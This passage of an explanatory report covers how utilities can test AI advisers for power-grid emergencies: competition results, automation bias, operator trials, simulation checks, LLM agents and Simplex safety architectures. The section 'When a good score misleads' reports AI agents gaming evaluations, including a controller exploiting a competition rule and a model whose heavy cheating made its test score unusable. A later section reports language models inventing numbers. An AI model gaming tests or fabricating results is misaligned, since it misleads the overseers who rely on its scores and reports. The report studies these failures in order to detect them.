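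On one simulated December morning, the winning agent survived the loss of a major line by taking 20 actions in four hours, some of them in sequences of three to five steps that a human operator would struggle to work out. It then failed after another line was lost, although the organisers thought a person could most probably have handled that loss. An agent that handles hard cases may therefore still fail in easier ones, so a company should test both.

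The 2021 edition added a measure of whether an agent can predict its own failures. Agents could send alarms to an imaginary operator with a limited attention budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before the failure, so that a person would have had time to study the problem. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best agent completed 16 of 24 weeks and gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures. In the other three, the alarm came too late, usually just after the opponent had disconnected an important line.

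Giving good warnings seems to become harder as the agent becomes more capable. The organisers tried a simple rule that raises an alarm when a line is out and another is overloaded, or when the loss of one more line would cause an overload. The rule gave a valid alarm in 21 of 24 scenarios when combined with an agent that never acted, but in only 13 when combined with a more skilled agent. The skilled agent could solve many of the problems that set off the alarm, so false alarms used up the budget.

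By 2026, results were much better. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach* completed 189 of 208 weeks on a larger grid. But even a perfect record would leave several questions open for a control room:

- The agents in the 2020 and 2021 contests saw the complete and correct state of the grid, so the contests did not test what happens when a switch position is wrong.
- Any loss of load ended the scenario. The agents could not cut load as a fallback action, and the organisers thought that two of the unfinished weeks in 2020 were nearly impossible without load cuts or voltage control.
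- No human operators took part. The 2021 attention budget is a formula, and nobody had to decide whether to believe an alarm.

The results also don't provide a value for *p*. A week contains 2,016 steps, and in most of them the right action is to do nothing. An agent that completes 91% of the weeks might give excellent advice nearly all the time but make one disastrous recommendation every few months. To estimate *p*, a company would need to pick out the moments when the grid was in danger and grade the advice given at each.

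### When a good score misleads

An agent or its developers may find a way to score well in a test that would be useless on a real grid. In the 2026 competition, the opponent could attack certain lines in each of three regions, but it called off an attack if any of those lines was already out of service. *A Rollout-Based Approach* describes how its controller exploits this rule by keeping one line in each region disconnected. Over 764 simulated weeks, this trick reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and increased the number of weeks the controller completed from 679 to 706. Storms and equipment failures don't follow such a rule, and a real attacker could choose another line and take advantage of the lost redundancy.

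The same rule can make sensible behaviour look bad. An agent that only reconnected lines completed 92 weeks, compared with 152 for one that did nothing. Restoring lines opened its regions to attack again, and it suffered almost three times as many attacks.

Agents can also pick up such habits in training without their developers intending it. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) uses the term "reward farming" for an agent that concentrates on its target reward and does poorly on other things that matter. Scoring the trained agents by a different measure, as that study did, is a simple way to look for the problem. The organisers of the 2021 competition looked for a similar problem, agents deliberately failing at a convenient moment after raising an alarm, and found no sign of it.

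A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed how much the rule for counting cheating can matter. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Sol on software tasks, not grid advice. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or uses a loophole.

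On that basis, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long. Leaving them out gave about 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

A utility can't use these numbers to estimate how often a grid adviser would exploit its tests, but they show that a company can run a careful test and still not get a usable result. A utility should define cheating in advance, have engineers read the successful runs as well as the failed ones, and report the score under each way of counting. It should consider the adviser to have passed only if it passes under all of them.

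### How advice changes people's decisions

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny, or to miss what the automation has missed. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied it in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather with one of three versions of a computer tool. In the first, pilots sketched routes and the computer worked out the consequences. The second let pilots request a route that met conditions they set. The third, the most automated, also proposed a route without being asked. In one scenario, the computer proposed a poor route because the tool did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who received a proposal from the computer were more likely to choose the poor route than those who had to sketch their own, even though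 they could explore alternatives.

This small study tested pilots, not grid operators, but the mechanism could easily carry over. People who see a plausible plan first tend to look for reasons why it works, and an operator who sees "split the busbar, 94%" may do the same. A company could test this by having some operators name their preferred action before they see the advice, though doing this in a real emergency would take up time.

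*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to do better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI. They also did worse than the stronger partner in tasks that involved making decisions, but results were more promising for creating content.

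This may not hold in a control room, because few of the experiments involved experts in an emergency, and the AI had no operational data that the person lacked. Researchers can also identify the "better of the two" afterwards, while a company has to choose beforehand. A utility may not be willing to let the adviser act alone, in which case the relevant comparison is between operators with the adviser and operators without it. Still, the analysis gives companies a good reason to measure the performance of the operators alone, the adviser alone, and both together. If the adviser alone does best, an operator who refuses its advice may be making things worse, and the company should find out why before adding more human checks.

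### Trials with operators

PNNL ran one of the few studies of an AI adviser for grid emergencies that put an experienced person in a realistic control room. PNNL's AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT) recommends actions when losing a component would push the grid beyond its limits. The participant worked through seven scenarios in a replica control room, each with and without ACAT, over three part-days that included training. He could consult an operations manual and test his solutions in a simulator before carrying them out.

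The only participant was a research engineer with control-room experience, so the results can reveal faults in ACAT but can't show how operators in general would use it. He took longer with the tool in four of the seven scenarios. In one, his time rose from 468 to 918 seconds, even though he had already solved that scenario without it. He said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself. ACAT identified locations by number, while operators know substations by name. It also recommended cutting load too often, although he solved every scenario without cutting any.

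In five of the seven scenarios, the participant trusted the manual more than ACAT on every measure. His average ratings in those scenarios, on a five-point scale, ranged from about 1.7 to 2.3 for ACAT and from 3.0 to 3.3 for the manual. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which also reports on a single participant, concludes that he often disregarded the recommendations and that this partly explains why his performance hardly differed with and without them. It adds that the team planned a larger study with several engineers.

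It is hard to say whether he was right to disregard the recommendations. Refusing to cut load when a cheaper solution exists is good judgement. But in two scenarios his solutions needed less intervention in the grid when he had ACAT, though his trust in it remained low. The study did not label each recommendation as right or wrong beforehand, so its results can't show which refusals were justified.

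It also recorded a mistake that had little to do with the quality of the advice. In one scenario with ACAT, the participant found a complete solution in the simulator but left out a step when he carried it out, because he was confident the rest would be enough. As a result, some equipment stayed outside its limits. A company should therefore measure what operators do, as well as whether they accept the advice.

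A test of TenneT's GridOptions tool had more favourable results. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied all eight senior operators who used it. Everyone completed a set of 11 tasks, six of them with little or no help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI tools was moderate, at 69. Three operators also worked freely with the tool and reported almost no workload. But the operators were planning for the next day, not dealing with an emergency. The results indicate that operators can find and read the tool's recommendations, but they don't show whether operators would notice a bad one, because the test included no case in which the tool gave poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues name such cases as a subject for further work.

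Larger experiments usually involve people with less experience. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) had 92 participants in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Each of four groups of 23 had a different level of support, and the most advanced level included an AI adviser. Comparing the groups helps to separate the effect of the AI from that of better alarms or instructions. However, the participants' average age was 25, and only some knew control-room work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, finds that dependence on lay participants is a general weakness of the field. About a third of the studies it covers used a simulated AI.

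### Seeding trials with wrong advice

A simulated adviser helps in testing operators because the experimenter knows which advice is wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 doctors and other clinicians on 12 emergency cases, six of which came with a recommendation. The simulated system was right 75% of the time. The researchers wanted enough wrong advice to measure its effect, but not so much that the clinicians would stop trusting the system. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) gave each participant five optimal suggestions, two mediocre ones and one that was the worst available, and varied the order between participants. It gave no feedback after each decision, so that participants could not work out how reliable the system was.

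A utility can do the same in its training simulator, but never on the live grid. The wrong advice should resemble mistakes that a real adviser could make. In one case, the advice might be based on a wrong switch position. In another, the split might relieve the line but leave the grid unable to survive the next loss. The operators should know that some advice will be wrong, but not which advice or how much of it.

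Two rates then summarise the result. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong advice with which the person's decision agrees, and under-reliance as the share of right advice from which it differs:

wrong advice accepted = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

right advice refused = right recommendations refused / all right recommendations

Suppose 20 operators each work through 12 cases, nine with right advice and three with wrong advice, for a total of 180 right and 60 wrong recommendations. If they follow 15 of the wrong recommendations and refuse 27 of the right ones, they follow 25% of the wrong advice and refuse 15% of the right advice. Their overall accuracy is (45 + 153)/240, or 82.5%, but that figure depends on the mix of cases, while the two rates show which kind of mistake the operators make. Another group should solve the same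 cases without advice. If 10% of its members choose the wrong action that the advice recommended, the advice is responsible for about 15 of the 25 percentage points.

The rates can go straight into the earlier calculation of expected losses. For a late busbar split, the adviser is right 98% of the time, a wrong split has a loss of 200 and a load cut has a loss of 1. With operators who accept 25% of wrong advice and refuse 15% of right advice, the expected loss is

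0.02 × 0.25 × 200 + 0.02 × 0.75 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.15 × 1 = 1.16,

not counting the cost of their time. This is much better than the loss of 4 from following the advice unchecked, but slightly worse than cutting load straight away. The operators' check would be worth having only if they accepted less than about 21% of the wrong advice. With 15 acceptances in 60 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 37%, so the company would need a larger trial to settle the matter.

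For an early split, where a wrong action has an average loss of about 20, refusals matter more. The same operators reduce the expected loss from 0.4 with unchecked advice to 0.26. But if they refused 30% of the right advice instead of 15%, the expected loss would be 0.41, and the company would do slightly better to let them follow all the advice unchecked.

Both rates may differ once the adviser is in service. Operators in this trial see wrong advice in a quarter of cases, but the real adviser is wrong in only 2%, and people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one. A trial at the realistic rate would need 3,000 cases to include 60 wrong recommendations. A practical compromise is to run this trial first, then slip an occasional wrong recommendation into routine simulator training over many months to see whether operators accept more of them as they get used to the adviser.

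## Simulating an action before carrying it out

Even careful operators might accept a quarter of the wrong advice they receive, because a wrong plan can look just like a right one on paper. A simulator gives them more evidence by applying the proposed action to a model of the grid and calculating the result before anyone operates a real switch.

Choi, Jain and Zhang, in *Digital Twin + AI*, place this step in Gary Klein's model of how experienced people make quick decisions. The operator recognises a problem as similar to an earlier one, recalls what worked then, and asks whether it will work now. The operator can use a simulation to answer that question, whether the proposed action comes from memory or from an AI adviser.

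### The procedure

A simulation starts from the latest state estimate, which gives the voltage at every *bus*, a point in the network model where lines, generators and customers connect. Software usually calculates a new estimate every few minutes from the model, measured flows and voltages, and switch positions. A digital twin loads the estimate automatically, but an engineer with a separate study model has to import the data first.

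The operator or the software then applies the action to a copy of the model. Opening a line is easy to simulate, but splitting a busbar requires each line, generator and customer to be on the correct half. Detailed models include the individual switches, so the software can determine the connections from the switch positions. Simpler models merge everything behind closed switches into one bus, so somebody has to assign the connections by hand. If they make a mistake, the simulator tests a different action from the one intended.

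Next, a solver calculates the power flow. It uses the generation, the demand and the changed network to find the voltages and line flows after the grid has settled. To test the N-1 rule, the software removes one component, solves the power flow again, puts the component back and moves on to the next.

If the grid's stability is in doubt, operators can run a *time-domain simulation* of the first seconds after the switching or after a further loss of equipment. This requires additional models of how generators, their controls and the protection equipment respond. Operators have reason to doubt stability if power has been oscillating, if a voltage is close to its limit, or if the action leaves a large generator weakly connected to the rest of the grid.

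The last step is to report every violation, with the component, the limit, the calculated value and the contingency that causes it. The report should also list the cases the solver could not calculate.

The times in the table are assumptions for a grid with 1,000 components, based on the hundredth of a second per calculation from the earlier example.

| Step | What it needs | What it gives | Time |
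|---|---|---|---|
| State estimate | Measurements, switch positions, network model | Present voltages and flows | Already available, but perhaps a few minutes old |
| Apply the action | State estimate and proposed switching | Changed copy of the grid | Seconds with a prepared case; minutes by hand |
| Full power flow | Changed grid, generation and demand | Voltages and flows after the action | 0.01 seconds |
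| Single contingencies | The same, with one component missing each time | Violations after each loss | 10 seconds |
| Time-domain simulation | Models of generators, controls and protection | Voltage, frequency and generator speed over 20 seconds | 40 seconds per case |
| Report | All results and limits | Violations and unsolved cases | Seconds to produce, about a minute to read |

Simulating 20 seconds of grid behaviour in steps of 5 milliseconds requires 4,000 steps. Each step takes about as long as one power flow, so the simulation takes 40 seconds. Running all 1,000 contingencies this way would take 11 hours on one processor, so in an emergency the operator can simulate only a few.

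### What the fast approximation leaves out

The power that flows through a line with reactance *x* depends on the voltages *V* at its two ends and on the angle θ between them. Ignoring losses,

flow from bus *i* to bus *j* = *V*ᵢ*V*ⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) / *x*.

The DC method assumes that every voltage is at its nominal value and that the angles are small. The flow is then (θᵢ − θⱼ)/*x*, so a computer can find all the flows at once by solving a set of linear equations. The method is called DC because these equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit.

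In a simple example, three buses are joined in a triangle by lines with equal reactance. 300 MW enters at bus 1 and leaves at bus 3. Nothing enters or leaves at bus 2, so lines 1–2 and 2–3 carry the same flow, and the angle at bus 2 is halfway between the angles at the other two buses. The angle difference along the direct line, 1–3, is therefore twice that along each of the other lines, and so is the flow. Line 1–3 carries 200 MW, and the other 100 MW goes through bus 2.

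Line 2–3 has a rating of only 90 MW, so it is overloaded. Suppose the adviser proposes opening line 1–2. The flow on line 2–3 drops to zero, which removes the overload, but all 300 MW now flows through line 1–3. That line is rated at 250 MW, so it is carrying 120% of its rating. An operator would have to check all the lines, not just line 2–3, to see that the action should be rejected.

The operator could instead reduce the load at bus 3 and the generation at bus 1 by the same amount. Only a third of each megawatt goes through line 2–3, so removing the 10 MW overload requires a 30 MW cut. That leaves 180 MW on the direct line and 90 MW on the other path, with every line within its rating. The grid still fails the N-1 rule, because if line 1–3 trips, all 270 MW goes through line 2–3, which is rated for a third of that. To survive that loss, the triangle could carry no more than 90 MW.

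The DC method finds all of these overloads, but it gives no information about voltage. To see what that can hide, let each line have a reactance of 0.1 in the per-unit system, where a power of 1 means 100 MW and a voltage of 1 means the nominal value. Suppose that generators hold bus 1 at its nominal voltage and the load at bus 3 draws no reactive power. If *X* is the total reactance between the two buses, *P* the power and δ the angle between them, the full AC equations reduce to

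sin 2δ = 2*XP* and *V*₃ = cos δ.

With all three lines in service, *X* is 0.067 and the voltage at bus 3 is 97.9% of nominal. With line 1–2 open, *X* is 0.1 and the voltage falls to 94.9%, just below a typical lower limit of 95%. The line also consumes reactive power, which brings its load to 126% of its rating instead of 120%.

The sine in the AC equations cannot exceed 1, so the single remaining line can deliver at most 500 MW to this load. At 600 MW the grid has no stable voltage, and the AC equations have no solution. The DC method would still return an answer of 600 MW on line 1–3. NESO warns that assuming near-nominal voltages, as the DC method does, leads to systematic errors on stressed grids, so the method may be unreliable in an emergency.

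The DC method's advantage is speed. At NESO's ratio of 18 to 1, testing 1,000 contingencies takes about 0.6 seconds instead of 10, which makes no difference to an operator. But on a grid with 10,000 components, where one AC calculation might take a tenth of a second, the AC test takes 17 minutes and the DC test less than one. A sensible compromise is to screen all the contingencies with the DC method, then run the AC calculation on the worst of them and on any known to cause voltage problems, since the screening won't pick those out.

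### Language models that run the simulator

Setting up a simulation takes skill and time, and several research groups want a language model to do it on request. An ordinary solver should still do the calculation. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, asked three language models to calculate power flows without a solver. On a standard test network of 118 buses, the average error per line was between 54 and 99 MW, depending on the model. When the same models could call a solver, the error was about 0.002 MW. Newer models may calculate better, but there is little reason to rely on them for this when an ordinary solver is fast and reliable.

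NREL's *eGridGPT* (2024) describes an early design of this kind from an American national laboratory. A language model assists the operator, and a digital twin simulates its recommendations. NREL presents the system as a concept meant to start a discussion, and expects the role of digital twins to grow from running automatic simulations to verifying answers from AI. Mylonas and colleagues point out that the published design includes this validation but no mechanism that blocks an answer at the moment of use. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the same laboratory under its new name, identifies abnormal and emergency operation as the area where operators most need assistance.

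*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several software agents. One reads the state of the network and lists the violations. A planner, based on a language model, then proposes a sequence of actions, with switching first, batteries second and load cuts last. Another agent carries out the plan in a *sandbox*, a copy of the network where mistakes do no harm. A validator runs the power flow again and either approves the result or restores the earlier state (*rollback*) and returns the task to the planner.

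Rollback is useful when searching for a plan, but it works because the sandbox is a file. On a real grid, reversing a switch doesn't restore a line that has tripped in the meantime. The validator's task is also narrower than an operator's. Grid-Agent checks for voltages outside their limits, overloaded lines and disconnected buses, but a plan can pass all three tests and still leave the grid unable to withstand the loss of another component. Zhang and colleagues tested Grid-Agent on small benchmark networks, including one with 30 buses and one with 69, and report that it resolved violations better than the methods they compared it with. They describe it as an exploration, not a finished product.

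GridDebugAgent, one of the systems that Rojas and colleagues built, shows how quickly such repairs become harder. It uses GPT-4o, an older model, to diagnose a fault, try a remedy in the simulator, look at the new violations and try again, for up to 50 rounds. They gave it 13 scenarios on each of three test networks:

| Network | Scenarios with every violation removed | Violations before and after, all scenarios |
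|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 48 → 8 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 128 → 67 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 321 → 162 |

The model repaired 17 of the 39 scenarios with the simulator and 3 without it. The simulator doesn't account for all of the difference, because the model working alone also had only one attempt. The average number of tool calls rose from 13 on the smallest network to 42.5 on the largest, where many runs ran out of rounds. A national grid has thousands of buses, so repairing one would require a better search method as well as a better language model.

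Mylonas and colleagues give the language model a smaller role in their digital twin. It chooses one of nine approved tools, fills in the request and comments on the result. A separate software layer checks the request, holds certain actions until the operator approves them, and inserts the simulator's numbers into the answer. The language model refers to each number by a label and cannot write the numbers itself.

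The researchers tested this design with 118 tasks, each run five times, on a model of the Greek transmission grid with 35 buses and 46 lines. The language model chose the right tool with the right settings in 96.5% of the runs that measured this, and the system completed 93.7% of all runs. In all 590 runs, the software layer blocked every unapproved action and every number without a source. When the researchers removed the layer, every number was supported in only 39% of the answers, and the language model invented values in all 30 runs where data were missing.

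A typical answer took 1.9 seconds and 95% arrived within 3.3 seconds, so speed is not the obstacle. With eight users at once, as might happen in an emergency, the typical time rose to 6.9 seconds and two of 120 requests timed out.

The Greek twin could not check a busbar split. It works with hourly data, and it divides the measured national load equally among 20 points because it has no data on the load at each one. The flows it calculates for individual lines may therefore be far from the real ones. It also does not model dynamics.

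RTE has connected language models to the simulator it uses for its own studies. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) report that an agent could load the network, set up the contingencies and retrieve the results in preliminary tests, including some on grids of realistic size. They have not yet measured how often it succeeds. To keep results short enough for the language model, their software filters out less important limit violations and makes the details available on request. An operator would need to know which violations the software treats as less important.

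Evidence from working operators is still missing. The published results for Grid-Agent and GridDebugAgent come from test networks, and Picault and Goubet have only planned their user studies. Mylonas and colleagues plan to compare operators with and without the assistant in a simulated control room, and to measure whether the operators notice when it has used the wrong data.

### Wrong or outdated input

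If a line tripped one minute ago and the state estimate is three minutes old, the simulator will treat the line as still in service. Operators can catch this immediately by checking the estimate's timestamp. A wrong switch position is harder to spot, but it often creates a mismatch between the estimate and the raw measurements, as it did at MISO in 2003.

The operator can check for both by comparing the simulator's starting values with the meter readings. In the running example, the meter shows the line at 112% of its rating. If the simulator starts at 106%, something is wrong. Scaling the predicted 94% by 112/106 gives 99%, so most of the expected margin may not exist. This crude correction takes seconds, though finding the cause would be better.

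Software that replaces a missing measurement with zero can make a loaded line appear unloaded. The Greek twin instead leaves the value blank and reports that the operating point is incomplete, so the operator knows the simulation has a gap.

### Missing dynamics

A power-flow calculation shows the state the grid would settle into, if it settles. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, stress that power-flow results alone cannot establish that a system stays stable after a disturbance. In the Iberian blackout, high voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. A power-flow calculation that assumes every generator stays connected would show the high voltage but not the chain of disconnections.

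This failure does not appear in the power-flow report, which can be free of violations. Warning signs, such as oscillations or voltages near the level at which generators disconnect, appear in the live data. Time-domain simulation helps, but it needs accurate protection and control settings for many generators that belong to other companies. Engineers can run these slow simulations in advance for typical grid conditions and give the control room a limit to stay below, such as a maximum flow on a group of lines.

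### A solver that finds no answer

An AC solver starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly until the errors are negligible. If the errors don't shrink, the solver fails to converge and stops without a result. This can happen because no solution exists, as at 600 MW in the triangle, or because the guess was too far off or a piece of data was faulty. A failure to converge therefore doesn't prove that the action is impossible, or that it is safe.

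When a simulation produces no results to compare with the limits, the most dangerous response is to report zero violations. The Greek twin marks such a case as unavailable. Meng and colleagues recommend keeping the solver settings, convergence logs and failed runs so that engineers can later find out what went wrong.

A second attempt can start from the last solved state and introduce the change gradually. In the triangle, the solver could begin at 300 MW and raise the transfer in steps of 50 MW. If it succeeds up to 500 MW and then fails from every starting point, the limit is probably real. Choi and colleagues describe an automated version for contingencies, in which a digital twin reruns the cases that the main analysis left unsolved or partly solved and classifies each as harmless, a controlled loss, or an uncontrolled loss of load and generation.

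The operator may have no time for this. Suppose that the solver fails on 1% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones. If the adviser is right 98% of the time, an action on which the solver fails is right with a probability of

0.98 × 0.01 / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.10) = 83%.

That is well below the 95% required for an early busbar split, so the operator should cut load if a second attempt would take too long.

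### An adviser and a simulator with the same errors

Many AI advisers use a simulator to search for recommendations or learn from one in training, so checking their advice in the same simulator can miss errors they share. The check can still catch a faulty shortcut in the adviser's calculation, such as a DC power-flow result that the full AC solution contradicts, but not a wrong line rating or reactance that the adviser and the simulator read from the same file.

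Model errors matter more when an optimiser searches many actions, because it picks the one with the best predicted result, and a prediction can look good because the model is wrong. Suppose an adviser compares 200 switching actions, each of which would actually leave the line at 100% of its rating. The model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The most favourable of 200 such errors is about 8 points on average, so the adviser will recommend an action with a predicted load of about 92%. Running the same model again won't reveal the error, because it will give the same prediction.

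With only 10 candidates, the average gap would be about 5 points, so a more thorough search produces a more optimistic prediction. The example exaggerates the problem by assuming that all the actions are equally good and that their errors are independent. If some actions are much better than others, the search will mostly find those, and the bias will be smaller.

GridDebugAgent's results have the same limitation. Rojas and colleagues judged each repair by running the power flow again, so the agent could not pass by falsely claiming success. But the agent used the same simulator to find the repairs, so its 17 successes are not evidence of how the repairs would work on a grid that differs from the model.

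Engineers can detect this bias by comparing predictions with measurements after real actions. If the lines that the adviser relieves regularly end up loaded a few points higher than predicted, the company can add that difference as a safety margin. It can also have the adviser test its best candidate actions on altered versions of the model, with different loads and line data, and recommend one that works in all of them. A check with a separately built model is a stronger test, because that model's errors are less likely to favour the same action.

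### A correct result with a wrong description

A language model can also misdescribe a correct simulation. In one example from Rojas and colleagues, GridDebugAgent disconnects a line, finds voltages of 1.07 and 1.09 at two buses, and attributes them to the outage. In another of their examples, the same two buses have the same voltages in a 14-bus test network with no line disconnected. If both examples use that network, as the matching numbers suggest, the high voltages existed before the outage, so the explanation gives the right numbers but the wrong cause.

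Inserting numbers automatically doesn't solve this, nor does it ensure that the model ran the right simulation. In three of the 60 power-flow runs on the Greek twin, the language model simulated the hour before or after the one requested. In three others, it was asked to simulate the loss of two lines but proposed simulating the loss of only one. An operator who approved that proposal without reading it closely would receive correct results for a less severe emergency than the one they asked about.

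Each answer from the Greek twin ends with the values, their times, the tool and its settings, so the operator can see these mistakes. People under pressure may not read those lines. A display that always shows the simulated action, the time of the data and the list of removed components in the same positions would probably help. For emergencies, the company could also add a button that bypasses the language model and sends the adviser's exact switching plan to the simulator.

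### The overloaded line

In the earlier budget, the operator has four minutes to check the busbar split, from minute 4 to minute 8. With a prepared case and the assumed calculation times, that is enough for the following:

| Minutes | Step | Result that rules out the split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | Compare the state estimate with the meters and confirm the switch positions | A mismatch that nobody can explain |
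| 5 to 5½ | Apply the split, run the full power flow and test every single loss | A new violation or an unsolved case |
| 5½ to 6 | Repeat with all loads and generation 5% higher | The line above its rating |
| 6 to 7 | Run a time-domain simulation of the split and of the worst single loss afterwards | Growing oscillations or generators disconnecting |
| 7 to 8 | Read the report and start the split | |

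If any of these results appears, the operator has until minute 11 to order the load cut. In the repeat run, the predicted 94% should rise to about 99%, which passes narrowly. If somebody has to spend two minutes entering the split by hand, the operator has to skip the repeat run and the time-domain simulation. Preparing a case for every busbar that the adviser might split is therefore some of the most useful work the company can do beforehand.

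Even after the full sequence, the operator won't know how the grid would behave in the first seconds after any of the 999 or so losses that nobody simulated in detail, or what would happen if two components failed together. Rising load later in the evening could bring the overload back. The data may also be wrong in a way that happens to match the meters, and the adviser may have chosen this split because of an error in the model.

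## Checking an action with fixed limits, proofs and a second model

A simulator can have the same error as the adviser. A company can also check advice with simple equipment that enforces fixed limits, a mathematical proof about the adviser's neural network, or a second AI. None of these checks relies on the adviser's account of its plan.

### Interlocks and relays

An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. In a substation, it can stop anyone from connecting a live line to earth. A protection relay measures current or voltage and opens a circuit breaker when the value passes a set limit. Both work the same way whether a person or an AI proposed the action, and engineers can test them thoroughly because they do so little.

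Protective relays mainly guard people and equipment, not the supply of power. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line prevents damage to the conductor but can start a cascading outage. An operator therefore can't treat a working relay as a reason to try a doubtful busbar split.

Dai and colleagues point out that prompts are not enforceable constraints. A company might tell a language model in its prompt never to overload a line, but the model may still propose an action that would. With a separate checker, the model only proposes actions, and other rules determine what happens to them.

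### The Simplex architecture

A relay acts when the system reaches a limit. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, acts earlier, while a simple, well-tested controller can still rescue the system. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, one slow and one fast. Engineers have proved that the slow one is correct but can't prove it for the fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, change or delete any, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list always ends up correctly sorted, and the sorting is usually fast.

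For many physical actions, no such test can show at once whether a command is the right one. Sha's less demanding rule for these cases is that the system rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows any other, even if it may not be the best. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the older control laws of the Boeing 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

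Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, set out the switching logic. At fixed intervals, a decision module does the following:

1. It reads the state of the system and the command from the complex controller.
2. It calculates which states the system could reach under that command during the next interval, and which it could be in at the end.
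3. It checks that none of the states along the way is unsafe.
4. It checks that every possible end state is *recoverable*, meaning that the simple controller could take over there and keep the system safe from then on.
5. If both checks pass, the complex controller continues. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

A state can be safe without being recoverable. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall 10 metres away is undamaged, but it can't stop in time. The logic works because the system starts in a recoverable state and the module only allows commands that keep the system recoverable.

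The rule for the overloaded line has the same structure, with the operator as the decision module and the load cut as the simple controller. The situation is recoverable until minute 11, the last moment to order the load cut.

Finding the recoverable states is the hard part for a system with many variables. One method uses a *barrier certificate*, a function that is negative in every unsafe state and can't go from positive to negative while the simple controller controls the system, so any state where the function is positive is recoverable.

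*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with its own power sources. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar panels' inverter, which had to stay within 3% of a reference value. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module predicted the certificate's value one step ahead, subtracted the largest possible prediction error, and switched controllers if the result was zero or less. It also switched if the state was too close to the edge of the range where the error estimate holds.

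The test of the switch used a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. The module took control about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit. It can return control to the neural network once the system seems likely to stay clear of the switching condition for several steps. The rule for switching back can be approximate, since a mistake there would reduce performance but not safety.

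The certificate had 41 terms with only the solar panels connected and 92 with a diesel generator and a battery as well. A national grid has thousands of components, so a company would probably have to apply the method to one substation or device at a time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove the backup controller safe beforehand by checking it while it runs, so a neural network can serve as the backup.

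### When the limits are too cautious

Software usually can't calculate the reachable states exactly, so it calculates a larger set that is certain to include them. Yang and colleagues warn that making this set much too large leaves many recoverable states unrecognised and causes unnecessary switches to the simple controller.

An unnecessary switch to the simple controller does little harm on the microgrid. The simple controller took 42–52% longer than the neural network to settle the voltage and left it about four times as far from the reference value, but the deviation was still small. For the overloaded line, however, an unnecessary switch means cutting load.

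Suppose that a limit blocks every wrong busbar split but also a share *f* of the right ones, and that the operator cuts load whenever it blocks one. If the adviser is right 98% of the time, the expected loss is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × *f* × 1.

For an early split, following the advice unchecked has an expected loss of 0.4, so the limit helps only if *f* is below about 39%. If the limit blocks half of the right splits, the expected loss is 0.51, and the company would do better without it even though it catches every mistake. For a late split, following the advice unchecked has an expected loss of 4 and cutting load immediately has a loss of 1, so the limit helps unless it blocks everything. A company can therefore use stricter limits as the deadline approaches.

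Simplex also depends on the backup working when it is needed. According to Sha, the simple part must run on time and be protected from faults in the complex software. Yang and colleagues assume reliable hardware, but emergencies on a power grid often begin with broken equipment. After a line trips, the grid responds differently, and a state that was recoverable before may no longer be. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) add a monitor that estimates the uncertainty in how the system behaves and can trigger the switch to the backup. They also add a backup controller designed to tolerate faults. Their version handles some kinds of physical failure, but not all.

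### Proving that a network never gives a forbidden answer

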